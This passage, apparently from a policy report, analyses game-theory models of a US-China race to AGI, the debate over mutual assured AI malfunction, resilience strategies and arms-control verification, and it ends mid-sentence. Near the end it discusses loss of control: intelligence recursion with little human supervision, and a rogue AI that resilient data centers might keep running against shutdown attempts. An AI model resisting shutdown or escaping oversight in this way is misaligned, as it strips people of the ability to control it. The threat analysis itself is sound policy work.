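This can trap countries in a race from which both expect a net loss. If *c* were 70, each would expect −10 from a mutual race, but a country that slowed down alone would expect −26. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar result with a different model. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which countries deploy AGI despite expecting a net loss, because they expect coming second to be even worse. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't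 change the payoffs. In the RAND model, by contrast, mutual restraint is also stable even when *c* is 70, so two countries that reached it would have no reason to abandon it.

In a coordination game, a country will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In this model, the confidence it needs is the racing gain divided by the cost, *c*. That is 16/30, or about 53 percent, if the cost is 30, and 10 percent if the cost is 160. An agreement therefore needs less trust when governments find AGI more frightening, provided that both are equally frightened.

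In this model, safety research can leave both countries worse off. Suppose researchers make hasty development less dangerous, so that *c* falls from 30 to 10. Two countries that were going to race anyway are better off, with 50 each instead of 30. But two countries that had been holding back, with 60 each, are now in a prisoner's dilemma and may end up with 50. Research that makes careful development faster doesn't have this drawback. If it raised *x* from 0.3 to 0.45, the racing gain would fall to 4, and restraint would be stable even with *c* at 10.

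A larger payoff for coming second has the same effect. If the second country could adopt AGI well enough to get 80 instead of 20, the gain from racing would again be 4. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore less likely if Jackson and others are right that adoption matters more than invention. A credible offer to share AGI's benefits would help for the same reason. If the second country could avoid the first country's mistakes and end up better off, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

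### Racing over many rounds

Countries can change course while AGI is still years away, so Abraham and colleagues also model a game with an indefinite number of rounds. In each round, there is a chance *p* that AGI does not arrive. If it doesn't, both countries collect a return on their AI progress so far and play again. Each gets *C* (unrelated to the cost *c*) if both chose baseline, and a country that accelerated alone gets *F*. When AGI does arrive, the countries receive the payoffs described above and the game ends.

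Suppose that each country sticks to one speed throughout. On average, *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds pass before the one in which AGI arrives, which is nine rounds if *p* is 0.9 and one round if *p* is 0.5. A country that accelerates alone gets the racing gain minus the cost once, at the end, but it gains or loses the difference between *F* and *C* in every round before that. Mutual restraint is stable if

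((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

If *c* is 10, racing alone brings a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. At *p* = 0.9, there are nine rounds in which restraint can make up for that, so *C* has to exceed *F* by only 0.67. At *p* = 0.5, there is one round, so *C* has to exceed *F* by 6.

A long wait therefore makes restraint easier, but only if restraint brings higher returns than racing in the meantime. It could if haste causes expensive accidents, but the faster developer may also have better products to sell. If *c* is 30 and racing alone brings 2 more per round than mutual restraint, restraint is stable at *p* = 0.5 but not at *p* = 0.9, where the extra returns add up to 18 over nine rounds, more than the 14 the racer loses at the end. Longer timelines could thus push countries toward a race they would otherwise avoid.

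### The threat of a permanent race

Countries could also respond to what their rival has done. In a strategy called the grim trigger, both start at baseline development and switch permanently to accelerated development if either one accelerates. The fear of a permanent race discourages each from accelerating first.

For example, suppose *c* is 10 and *p* is 0.9. Each round brings 5 to each country if both hold back, 7 to a country that races alone and 4 to each if both race. Mutual restraint is then worth 60 plus nine rounds of 5, or 105. A country that raced alone until AGI arrived would expect 66 plus nine rounds of 7, or 129, so restraint would collapse if the rival never responded. But if the rival notices after one round and races from then on, racing first is worth only about 90. The threat of this response makes restraint stable, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

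The threat works only if the rival notices cheating in time. In this example, a country that cheats in secret for five rounds before the rival responds expects a payoff of about 104, slightly less than it would get from restraint. If it stays hidden for six rounds, it expects about 106, which is more than restraint would give it. Abraham and colleagues therefore consider verification even more important when the game is repeated than when it is played once. Without some way to check on each other, such as monitoring large data centers, neither country can make the threat effective.

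The grim trigger also has no way to recover from a mistake. If American intelligence wrongly concluded that China had accelerated, both countries would race until AGI arrived. A government might prefer a milder threat, such as racing for a few rounds and then offering to return to restraint, though this would discourage cheating less.

Cheating becomes harder to deter as AGI gets close. If the model leaves out the interim returns, a country cheats only in the hope that AGI will arrive before the rival can respond. The threat then deters cheating only if the chance that AGI arrives in the next round, 1 − *p*, times the racing gain is less than the cost *c*. With a racing gain of 16 and a cost of 10, the threat works when that chance is 50 percent and fails when it is 70 percent. An agreement could therefore hold for years and then break down just before AGI arrives, which is the moment the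 countries made it for.

A country that expects cooperation to break down may stop cooperating before it does. In game theory, cooperation fails if players know how many times they will repeat a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody can be punished there for defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping *p* constant and the end uncertain, though they acknowledge that the chance of AGI might rise as knowledge accumulates.

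### Testing the assumptions

Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral" and list many ways future work could change it. Some of its assumptions favor racing or restraint, although its arithmetic does not, and changing those assumptions can produce a different game.

In these payoffs, two racing countries create no more danger than one. This is doubtful, because two hasty projects have more chances to go wrong, and each would push the other to cut more tests. Suppose instead that the danger lowers each country's payoff by 10 if one country races and by 30 if both do. A country whose rival holds back still prefers to race, for 66 instead of 60. But a country whose rival races now gets 34 by holding back and only 30 by racing, so it holds back.

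Game theorists call this situation chicken, after the dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Each government would want to convince the other that it will race no matter what, perhaps by announcing a huge national program, and the result could be disastrous if both did so. Chicken arises when racing is sufficiently more harmful if both countries do it, though Abraham and colleagues consider it generally unrealistic under their assumptions.

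The model also subtracts the full cost *c* from both countries' payoffs if either accelerates, even when the careful country reaches AGI first. That makes sense for dangers the race itself creates, such as war. It makes less sense for a loss of control, which would depend on how carefully the winner had built its system. If the cost arose only when an accelerating country came first, a careful country with a racing rival would avoid it 30 percent of the time. Racing would still bring the gain of 16, but if *c* were above about 53, the added expected cost would exceed that gain, and restraint would be the better choice even against a racing rival.

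The assumption that both countries see the risks the same way matters especially for diplomacy. Suppose American leaders put the cost at 10 while Chinese leaders put it at 30. The Americans will race whatever China does. The Chinese would prefer mutual restraint, but if they know what the Americans think, their best response is to race too. So one confident government is enough to start a race, and even two worried governments could end up in one if each wrongly believed that the other was confident. Both governments need to know that AGI is dangerous, that the other side thinks so, and that the other side knows they think so.

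Abraham and colleagues do not model companies as separate players because they assume that governments guide companies' choices. But companies built the leading American AI models, and a company has less reason for caution than its government, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If two companies faced the same prizes as the countries in the example but bore only a third of a cost of 30, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments were in a coordination game. Even if the governments agreed to go slowly, they might still have to stop their own companies from racing.

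In the model, someone always reaches AGI, even if both sides keep to baseline development and avoid the cost *c*. The model is therefore about how fast AGI is developed, and it doesn't cover an agreement not to build AGI at all. Uncertainty about whether AGI is possible would matter less than it might seem, because a 50 percent chance, for example, would halve both the gain from racing and any cost that arises only when AGI arrives, leaving the comparison between them unchanged.

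### Unequal rivals

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build on the RAND model but let one country be ahead. Each country chooses between racing to superintelligence, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that country wins, and pausing to make its system completely safe. They take the 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers, though they note that such surveys are very uncertain. They measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

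Suppose the winner takes everything, a modest lead would usually decide the race, and neither rival has a lead. The formulas then give two thresholds for the harm from a disaster, measured against the value of a safe win. Below about 1.6 times that value, both countries race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a coordination game. Above that, pausing is better whatever the rival does, because the danger depends on the winner's own caution. Most people would presumably put extinction far above the upper threshold, but leaders who doubt that it could happen might put the harm much lower.

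The outcome can be different when one country is ahead. Suppose that the leader is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both countries race or both pause, and that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader pauses, since it would still win about 62 percent of the time against a racing rival. The country behind races because the pause gives it a better chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". If they are right, the government that is behind may be the hardest to persuade to pause, and an American pause while the United States is ahead would not by itself lead China to pause too.

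They also find that restraint is easier when nobody can be sure what it takes to win. If this uncertainty doubles, the lower threshold for evenly matched rivals falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Kreps considers uncertainty about a rival's progress a cause of war. That is a different kind of uncertainty, since a government can know exactly how many chips its rival has and still not know whether they will be enough to win.

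Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous, which would move the world toward a stable moratorium. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the safety institutes that several governments founded and President Biden's executive order on AI. But President Trump has since revoked that order, so official concern can also fall. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This is a reason to look closely at the evidence they chose, though it does not affect the mathematics.

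### The case against calling it a prisoner's dilemma

Some critics of racing think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong comparison. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which both sides do best under mutual restraint. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets nothing.

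Katzke and Futerman argue that the more power superintelligence would give its owner, the more dangerous it would be to race for it. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any rival. If so, China would have a reason to attack before the Americans finished. A system able to defeat a superpower would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. And the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government, so a race to protect democracy could end it.

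This is a good objection to treating the prize and the danger as unrelated, as Abraham and colleagues do. It doesn't prove that restraint is stable, because that depends on whether the danger or the prize grows faster. If *A* in the RAND example doubled to 200, the gain from racing would rise from 16 to 36, and restraint would be stable only if the cost exceeded 36. Katzke and Futerman also limit their claim to superintelligence. They accept that a country that didn't lead the development of AGI might still benefit by spreading it through its economy.

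The paper uses its model to argue that verification can be far from perfect. With the model's payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is doing the same is more than 11 percent. The paper even suggests that two governments might only need to show each other that they are rational. That seems too optimistic, because a rational government that considered the danger small would still race. Each side would also have to know how the other judged the danger.

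Another example shows why a government that fears superintelligence might build it anyway. In this example, American leaders think building it carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. They also think that if they don't build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which they consider as bad as losing control. Leaders who care only about national survival will build it. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building it to 5 percent, they would stop.

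In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the prisoner's dilemma as the view of people who favor racing, and reject it. They concede that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. A government also influences its rival, so racing makes the rival more likely to race. Abraham and colleagues leave this influence out of their one-round game, in which both countries choose at the same time, but it is central to the grim trigger.

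*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, was partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that fear of doom cannot deter anyone from building AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. If only one side builds it, that side either wins or causes a disaster for everyone by losing control of it. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first.

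Building alone is worthwhile if the chance of keeping control times the value of winning is greater than the chance of losing control times the harm of doom. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the two balance at a 50 percent chance of losing control, so Ash would be right. The balance point falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Mutual restraint is stable when the chance of losing control is above the balance point, but below it the race is a prisoner's dilemma, which the essay concedes in a footnote despite its title.

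The conclusion therefore depends on how decision-makers compare winning with doom. One commenter objected that the benefit of winning could equal or exceed the harm of doom. For example, a leader who expected superintelligence to cure aging might think the choice was between dying in a few decades and living almost forever. Such a leader would accept a much higher risk for everyone than the essay assumes.

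*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) makes the related point that going fast is not clearly good even for someone selfish. The developers' visible hurry, which is why people call AI a race, shows only that they believe speed is worth it. The models support her point when the cost is high enough. In the version of the RAND model where a careful winner avoids the cost, if two countries were racing hard at *c* = 60, each would do better by slowing down, even if the other did not.

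### Root's model of mutual sabotage

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country affects its rival only through the speed of its own development. In June 2026 Root published a RAND paper with a model in which the United States and China can also sabotage each other. He finds that the two economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but that the dominant outcome of a single round is for each to sabotage the other.

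He then adds features of the real rivalry one at a time. The prospect of a wonder weapon and the possibility of a preemptive strike both make the competition worse. Repeating the game does too, although Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support restraint. The two results are compatible, because repetition helps only if each side expects the other to punish cheating and reward restraint. A country that might soon have a decisive weapon has less reason to fear punishment, and countries that begin by sabotaging each other can keep doing so indefinitely.

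Root finds room for cooperation only when he includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The two countries might then cooperate to prevent proliferation. This resembles the point in the simpler model where *c* exceeds the racing gain, but it could come worryingly late. If each round of rivalry added 2 to the expected cost, the cost would not pass a racing gain of 16 until the ninth round. By then the better outcome would depend on trust, and the countries would have good reasons to trust each other less than when they started.

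## Threatened sabotage or resilience

The two countries in Root's model sabotage each other even though both would gain more by cooperating. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They expect any great power to try to disable a rival project close to superintelligence, because the rival might use the system to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that bid for dominance would face escalating sabotage, from covert interference with its training runs to physical attacks on its data centers, giving it good reason not to try. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous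 AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with rivals.

On 13 March 2025, days after the proposal appeared, three RAND researchers published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered them and other critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

### Whether rivals could see a bid in time

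A government that wants to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence has to detect the attempt first. Rehman and colleagues doubt that intelligence about foreign AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and they see no obvious threshold at which to attack. Iskander Rehman returns to this problem in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials would not believe that their nuclear monopoly had ended, and a new superintelligence would leave no such trace in the air.

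Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a threshold, which they call intelligence recursion. It begins when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, with each generation building the next. They say most projections allow months to years between that point and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit by taking down the power grid.

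The power grid is a poor comparison. If it failed, everyone would know, and the only doubt would be about the American response. With recursion, rivals would also be unsure whether it had begun. A laboratory might hand 60 percent of its research to AI, then 80 percent, then 95 percent. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, that a country could advance in steps each too small to provoke an attack.

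False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose 10 of 200 suspicious projects are real bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the others. They would raise 28 alarms, of which 19 would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, an objection the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold had also raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. They reply to both critics that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM, and they want governments to reduce it through transparency and inspections. That is reasonable, but it means MAIM would work best between governments that already let each other look inside their data centers.

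### Whether sabotage would work

Rehman and his coauthors argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading AI projects are fragile because they depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. They add that most laboratories have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

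Both claims could be true, because destroying a country's whole AI industry is much harder than spoiling one training run. But developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can often restart from the last good copy. The Stuxnet malware, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Sabotage might likewise delay an AI program without ending it, and the saboteur would have to keep finding new ways in.

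Delaney suggests a subtler method, in which China hides malicious code in an American training run or just claims to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to use the finished model for military work, even if nobody had tampered with it. This would cost China much less than a missile strike, but it would not stop a developer from using the model for further research.

In *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis also questions whether sabotage can deny a state progress in AI. The answer matters for deterrence because a rival that expects to recover in a few weeks has little reason to give up.

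### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman and his coauthors argue that even a believable threat might fail, because a country that stops its program to avoid an attack loses the program anyway. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a country and a rival has a 90 percent chance of destroying the project. Continuing is worth 10 on average, before counting the money spent and any other damage from the attack, while stopping is worth nothing. A country that finished before the attack might also be able to prevent it.

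Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival from pursuing superintelligence. They would aim the most serious threats at especially risky methods such as recursion, which would push the rival toward safer ones. A determined rival would also have to spend money protecting its project that could otherwise go to research.

This is a good answer to the RAND argument because it gives the threatened country something to keep. Suppose a slower program without recursion is worth 40 and rivals will leave it alone, while recursion is worth 100 if it succeeds. If recursion carries a 70 percent chance of losing everything, its expected value is only 30, and the country should avoid it. At a 50 percent chance, its expected value is 50, and the threat doesn't deter the country. The bargain also depends on rivals being able to tell the slower program from a dash for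 superintelligence. If they can't, they may attack both, and then the country gains nothing by holding back.

The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his coauthors call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and regard sabotage as self-defense. Most of the sabotage they call preemptive would usually be classed as preventive, because a laboratory training a model is not about to attack anyone. Governments would therefore find such sabotage hard to justify under existing law. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

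### Whether it would escalate

The critique's most serious objection is that MAIM would commit both countries to starting a war over ambiguous evidence. Each would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoia, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that superintelligence creates by itself. Frightened governments would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had written a doctrine for it. MAIM would at least give them a known series of steps, starting with minor interference, and time to talk between steps. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an early act of sabotage could serve as a message that the rival had crossed a line.

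Delaney points out that a rival could also misread an attack on its AI infrastructure as more serious than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is closely tied to its economy and armed forces. A data center that trains a new model might also run hospital software and military logistics. To limit this danger, people who favor MAIM could build data centers in remote places, away from other critical facilities.

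Delaney also separates the question of whether something like MAIM will happen from whether governments should want it to. On the first question, he estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these estimates put the chance of something like MAIM at about 25 percent. They are one analyst's guesses, and the result would be 51 percent if each step had an 80 percent chance, or about 13 percent if each had a 50 percent chance.

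Hendrycks and Khoja argue persuasively that some sabotage is likely in a tense race, but that doesn't show governments would be safer if they made sabotage official policy. A declared doctrine would give military planners a reason to prepare attacks in detail and the other side a reason to expect them.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

During the Cold War, each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither had much reason to strike first. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic by making striking first the normal way to keep the peace.

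Peter Wildeford and Delaney made a related case in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argued that a nuclear power can be fairly sure of being able to retaliate and of knowing whom to retaliate against, but that neither is true of AI sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these comparisons apply the wrong standard. MAIM works by disabling a project, so it doesn't depend on retaliation. The risk of sabotage can deter even a developer who would never learn who was responsible. They offer American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program as a closer parallel. They also want MAIM to last only some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify.

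This reply preserves the logic of MAIM but loses the best evidence for it. If MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is little evidence that MAIM would be stable. The Iranian parallel is not reassuring either, because Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Rehman's later essay adds that the early nuclear powers built their bombs in secret government facilities, whereas private companies own most of America's leading AI laboratories. He warns that hostile states may exploit this difference unless Washington makes clear how it would respond to an attack on the laboratories. He suggests that the government may need to declare some of them off limits in a conflict. This would be the reverse of MAIM, which depends on keeping such laboratories open to attack.

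### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr later proposed his own strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, on RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Substack. He thinks advanced AI is more likely to bring a growing series of separate dangers, such as a new pathogen or an attack on the power grid, than a single sudden shift in power. Threatening to destroy China's data centers would do little about most of these dangers.

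Mazarr's strategy begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The two countries could also coordinate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but thinks promises could support further measures. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible about foreign AI, to trace attacks and recognize a loss of control early. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

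Mazarr emphasizes resilience most. The country would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could disable it in a surprise attack. It would prepare the rest of society with much stronger cybersecurity, better disaster recovery and practice in running essential services when some systems have failed. It would also keep the ability to retaliate in many ways.

Some of these elements conflict. Spies who map China's data centers to understand Chinese progress also collect much of the information needed to bomb those centers. Chinese officials would have to trust that the United States wanted the information only for reassurance. The promises Mazarr proposes would be more believable if the two governments gave each other some of this information openly.

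The plan also depends on his expectation that progress will be gradual and uneven. If leaders instead saw one country pulling rapidly ahead, they would find it hardest to keep a promise not to interfere, and the promise would also matter most then.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

Karl Mueller, who also co-wrote the critique, developed a different alternative with David Frelinger in April 2026. Its name comes from nuclear planning, in which a force "rides out" an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate. Submarines at sea and missiles in hardened silos can do this, which gives a president time to find out whether a warning is real. A commander whose bombers are parked together on one airfield may feel forced to launch them at the first warning, because too few would survive an attack to retaliate.

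Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in two ways. They want to make the American AI ecosystem resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little and technological progress could continue. They also want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which may change quickly. If China fielded a new kind of drone swarm, for example, the American military would need to find a defense before China could exploit its advantage.

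Rideout is meant to prevent a strategic disaster during the race to AGI, whatever course the race takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It is not meant to win the race or to slow it, so someone who favors a crash program and someone who favors a treaty could both support much of it.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, according to an unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026). Both would work with the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office to spot dangerous uses of AI and develop countermeasures. The reviewer doubts that new bureaucracies would make the government faster. The reviewer also thinks Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves, because they reject MAIM partly because nobody can reliably detect when a rival is close to AGI, yet they expect an intelligence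 center to detect new military threats in time.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. A military usually has to test a new weapon and train people to use it, which gives spies more to observe than a model inside a data center does. Mistakes about weapons also matter less, because a government that wrongly believes China has a new drone swarm wastes money on a defense, while under MAIM a similar mistake could lead it to sabotage a harmless project.

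### What resilience would cost

The reviewer says Frelinger and Mueller consider Rideout relatively cheap, but doubts that it is. The cost depends largely on what the government protects. Offline copies of model weights, spare electrical transformers and security for leading researchers cost little compared with a large data center. Moving data centers underground would cost far more. Spreading a training run across many sites would protect it from a single attack but could slow it down, because the chips have to keep exchanging results.

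Suppose a company can produce 100 units of AI research a year at one large site, or a total of 90 at ten smaller ones because of such delays. An attack would destroy the large site or one of the small ones. Spreading out would raise the company's expected output only if the chance of an attack were above about 11 percent a year. A company that thought the risk was 3 percent would stay at the large site.

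The country might still want the company to move. Dispersal makes an attack less tempting, which benefits everyone who would suffer in a war, but the company bears the cost. The government would probably have to pay for some of this protection or require it by law. It would also have to decide how much the protection could slow American AI before it undermined Mazarr's aim of keeping up with rivals.

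### Whether resilience looks like a threat

Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. The original proposal drew an analogy with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. A country with good defenses might have felt safe enough to strike first, so each side's vulnerability helped protect the other.

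A fortified data center could cause the same fear, because it protects an attempt to gain a decisive advantage as well as protecting its owner from an unprovoked attack. The blog reviewer warns that Beijing might take American hardening as preparation for such an attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

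The disagreement affects cybersecurity decisions. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work might forgo the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see into AI projects and disrupt them without bombs. But weaknesses that let China sabotage an American model could also let it steal the model. Deliberately leaving them in place would therefore undermine another part of MAIM's strategy, keeping dangerous AI from spreading.

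Some kinds of resilience should cause rivals little alarm. A backup water supply or a hospital that can work without the internet does not help a country dominate anyone. An underground complex for training secret models is much more ambiguous. So are some ways of countering enemy forces, because software that can disable an attacking drone swarm might also disable a defending one. A government that followed Rideout could reduce suspicion by starting with civilian services and explaining what it was protecting. But rivals have the most reason to attack the facilities whose protection would alarm them most.

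### If a lead is decisive or control is lost

The blog reviewer's main objection to Rideout is that self-improving AI might advance too fast for anyone to ride out. A country could protect every data center and still find a year later that its rival's systems were far more capable than its own.

The nuclear analogy is weakest here, because an old missile that survives an attack can still destroy a city, even if the enemy has newer missiles, while an old AI model may be nearly useless against a much better one. Resilience would keep American laboratories running and improve the United States' chance of staying close to its rival, but it could not guarantee that. If the rival's lead became decisive, the United States would have only its nuclear forces and any systems the rival's AI could not reach to protect it.

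Rideout is more useful if a first-mover advantage is real but limited. A country that can hold out for two years is much better off if it needs 18 months to catch up than if it needs ten years. Brian Jackson argues in his July 2026 paper for RAND that resilience becomes more important as AI risks grow more severe and spread more easily from one system to another. In a mild future, resilience mainly protects profits and market positions, but in a bad one it could determine whether an organization or even a nation survives.

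Resilience would also help in some cases where people lost control of an AI. A country with separate networks, manual controls and tested backups could keep supplying water and electricity while it fought a rogue AI. But protecting data centers could make matters worse if the AI were running in them. Backup power, duplicate sites and defenses against remote interference are meant to keep the computers running during an attack, but they could also keep them running when people were trying to turn them off. Resilient data centers would therefore need a reliable shutdown method that neither a foreign enemy nor the AI could take over.

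MAIM has one clear advantage over Rideout, which is that its threats of sabotage would make a loss of control less likely if they discouraged intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja regard recursion as a likely way to lose control, because AI systems would be designing their successors with very little human supervision. Rideout does not try to change the pace of development, so it could limit the damage from an accident but would do little to prevent one. A government that wanted to slow the most dangerous research without threatening its rival's laboratories would need the rival's consent.

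## Agreements between the United States and China

Getting China's consent would take diplomacy. In August 2025 the RAND researchers Michael Chase and William Marcellino published a paper on where each of Mitre and Predd's five problems gives the two countries reason to fight, compete or cooperate. They accept that the risk of conflict could rise if either country achieved AGI. But they think AGI could also give both governments a reason to reduce risks together, and that at least some cooperation would probably help both avoid outcomes that neither wants.

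The table below applies Chase and Marcellino's question to each of the five problems. The answers are inferences from the other studies of each problem, not Chase and Marcellino's findings.

| Problem | Reason to fight | Reason to compete | Reason to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Strike before the rival's weapon is ready | Get the weapon, or a defense against it, first | Keep cyberattacks away from nuclear command systems |
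| Systemic shifts | Weak, because the change is slow | Strong: markets, chips and military adoption | Weak, apart from trade that benefits both |
| Empowered nonexperts | Weak, unless one country blames the other for an attack | Weak, though restricting models may cost sales | Strong: a pandemic would reach both |
| Artificial entities | Retaliation against the wrong culprit | Skip safety tests to finish first | Strong: both would face agents that nobody controls |
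| Instability | Attack while the rival's project is unfinished | Hide progress | Avoid a war that neither wants |

The United States and China have the most reason to cooperate against dangers from third parties, such as terrorists or a rogue AI, and the least where one country's gain is the other's loss. This favors narrow agreements over a general treaty on AI, although shared dangers are hard to separate from competition in practice. For example, American officials would struggle to explain how they test whether models can help someone make bioweapons without revealing something about what their best models can do.

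### Why cooperation would need deliberate effort

Chase and Marcellino argue that cooperation will require "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" (quoted in RAND's *Reducing AI Risks*, 2025) and that this effort is urgent. A shared interest is not enough, because in the game-theory models two countries that would both prefer restraint can still race if each doubts the other.

Talks are also slow. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to CISS, the Tsinghua center that co-hosts them. The two sides have produced three reports just to define terms. More recently, members of both delegations wrote essays for Brookings on whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse of AI by non-state actors, and whether other countries would have to join.

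In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller gives another reason to start early. A country's reputation changes slowly, and foreign observers tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. If a government began to reassure its rival only shortly before AGI arrived, the rival would probably not believe it. He adds that restraint may improve a reputation less than racing damages it.

Mueller also considers what the United States could offer. If Beijing welcomed American leadership in AI, it would have no reason to attack American laboratories, but he calls this an ambitious hope for now. More modest options include joint projects between American and Chinese companies and greater openness about American plans. He thinks ongoing rewards that depend on good behavior work best. By that reasoning, yearly access to an American medical AI would be a better inducement than a single shipment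 of chips, because China would lose something by breaking the agreement. But sharing technology could also make China better able to attack, so he does not think the United States can maximize both reassurance and protection.

### Why arms control fits AI badly

Vaynman and Volpe argue in the same collection that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart. A state can disguise military work as civilian, and inspectors would have to look inside both its companies and its military to detect this.

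Efforts to ban biological weapons have run into both parts of this problem. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret program, partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical organization. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections that other countries had proposed, partly because inspectors might learn the secrets of American companies and biodefense laboratories.

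Nuclear agreements have worked better, but under favorable conditions. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) concludes that an international structure like the one for nuclear technology might suit AI that poses serious risks, requires substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, he suggests the governance of genetic engineering as a model, and he urges caution about using the governance of encryption as one.

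Training a leading model meets his conditions for the nuclear approach fairly well because it takes many chips, but running a published model does not meet them. The same system could therefore need one kind of governance during training and another after its release.

### What inspectors would have to see

Suppose the two governments banned training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. A data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, working at typical efficiency, would take nine to ten months to reach that limit. It would draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records could therefore reveal that it existed, but not whether its chips were training a banned model or answering customers' questions. A government could also split the work among ten data centers of 10,000 chips each, which would slow the training somewhat but make each site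 look more ordinary.

Inspectors would need different evidence for different promises, and most of it is sensitive:

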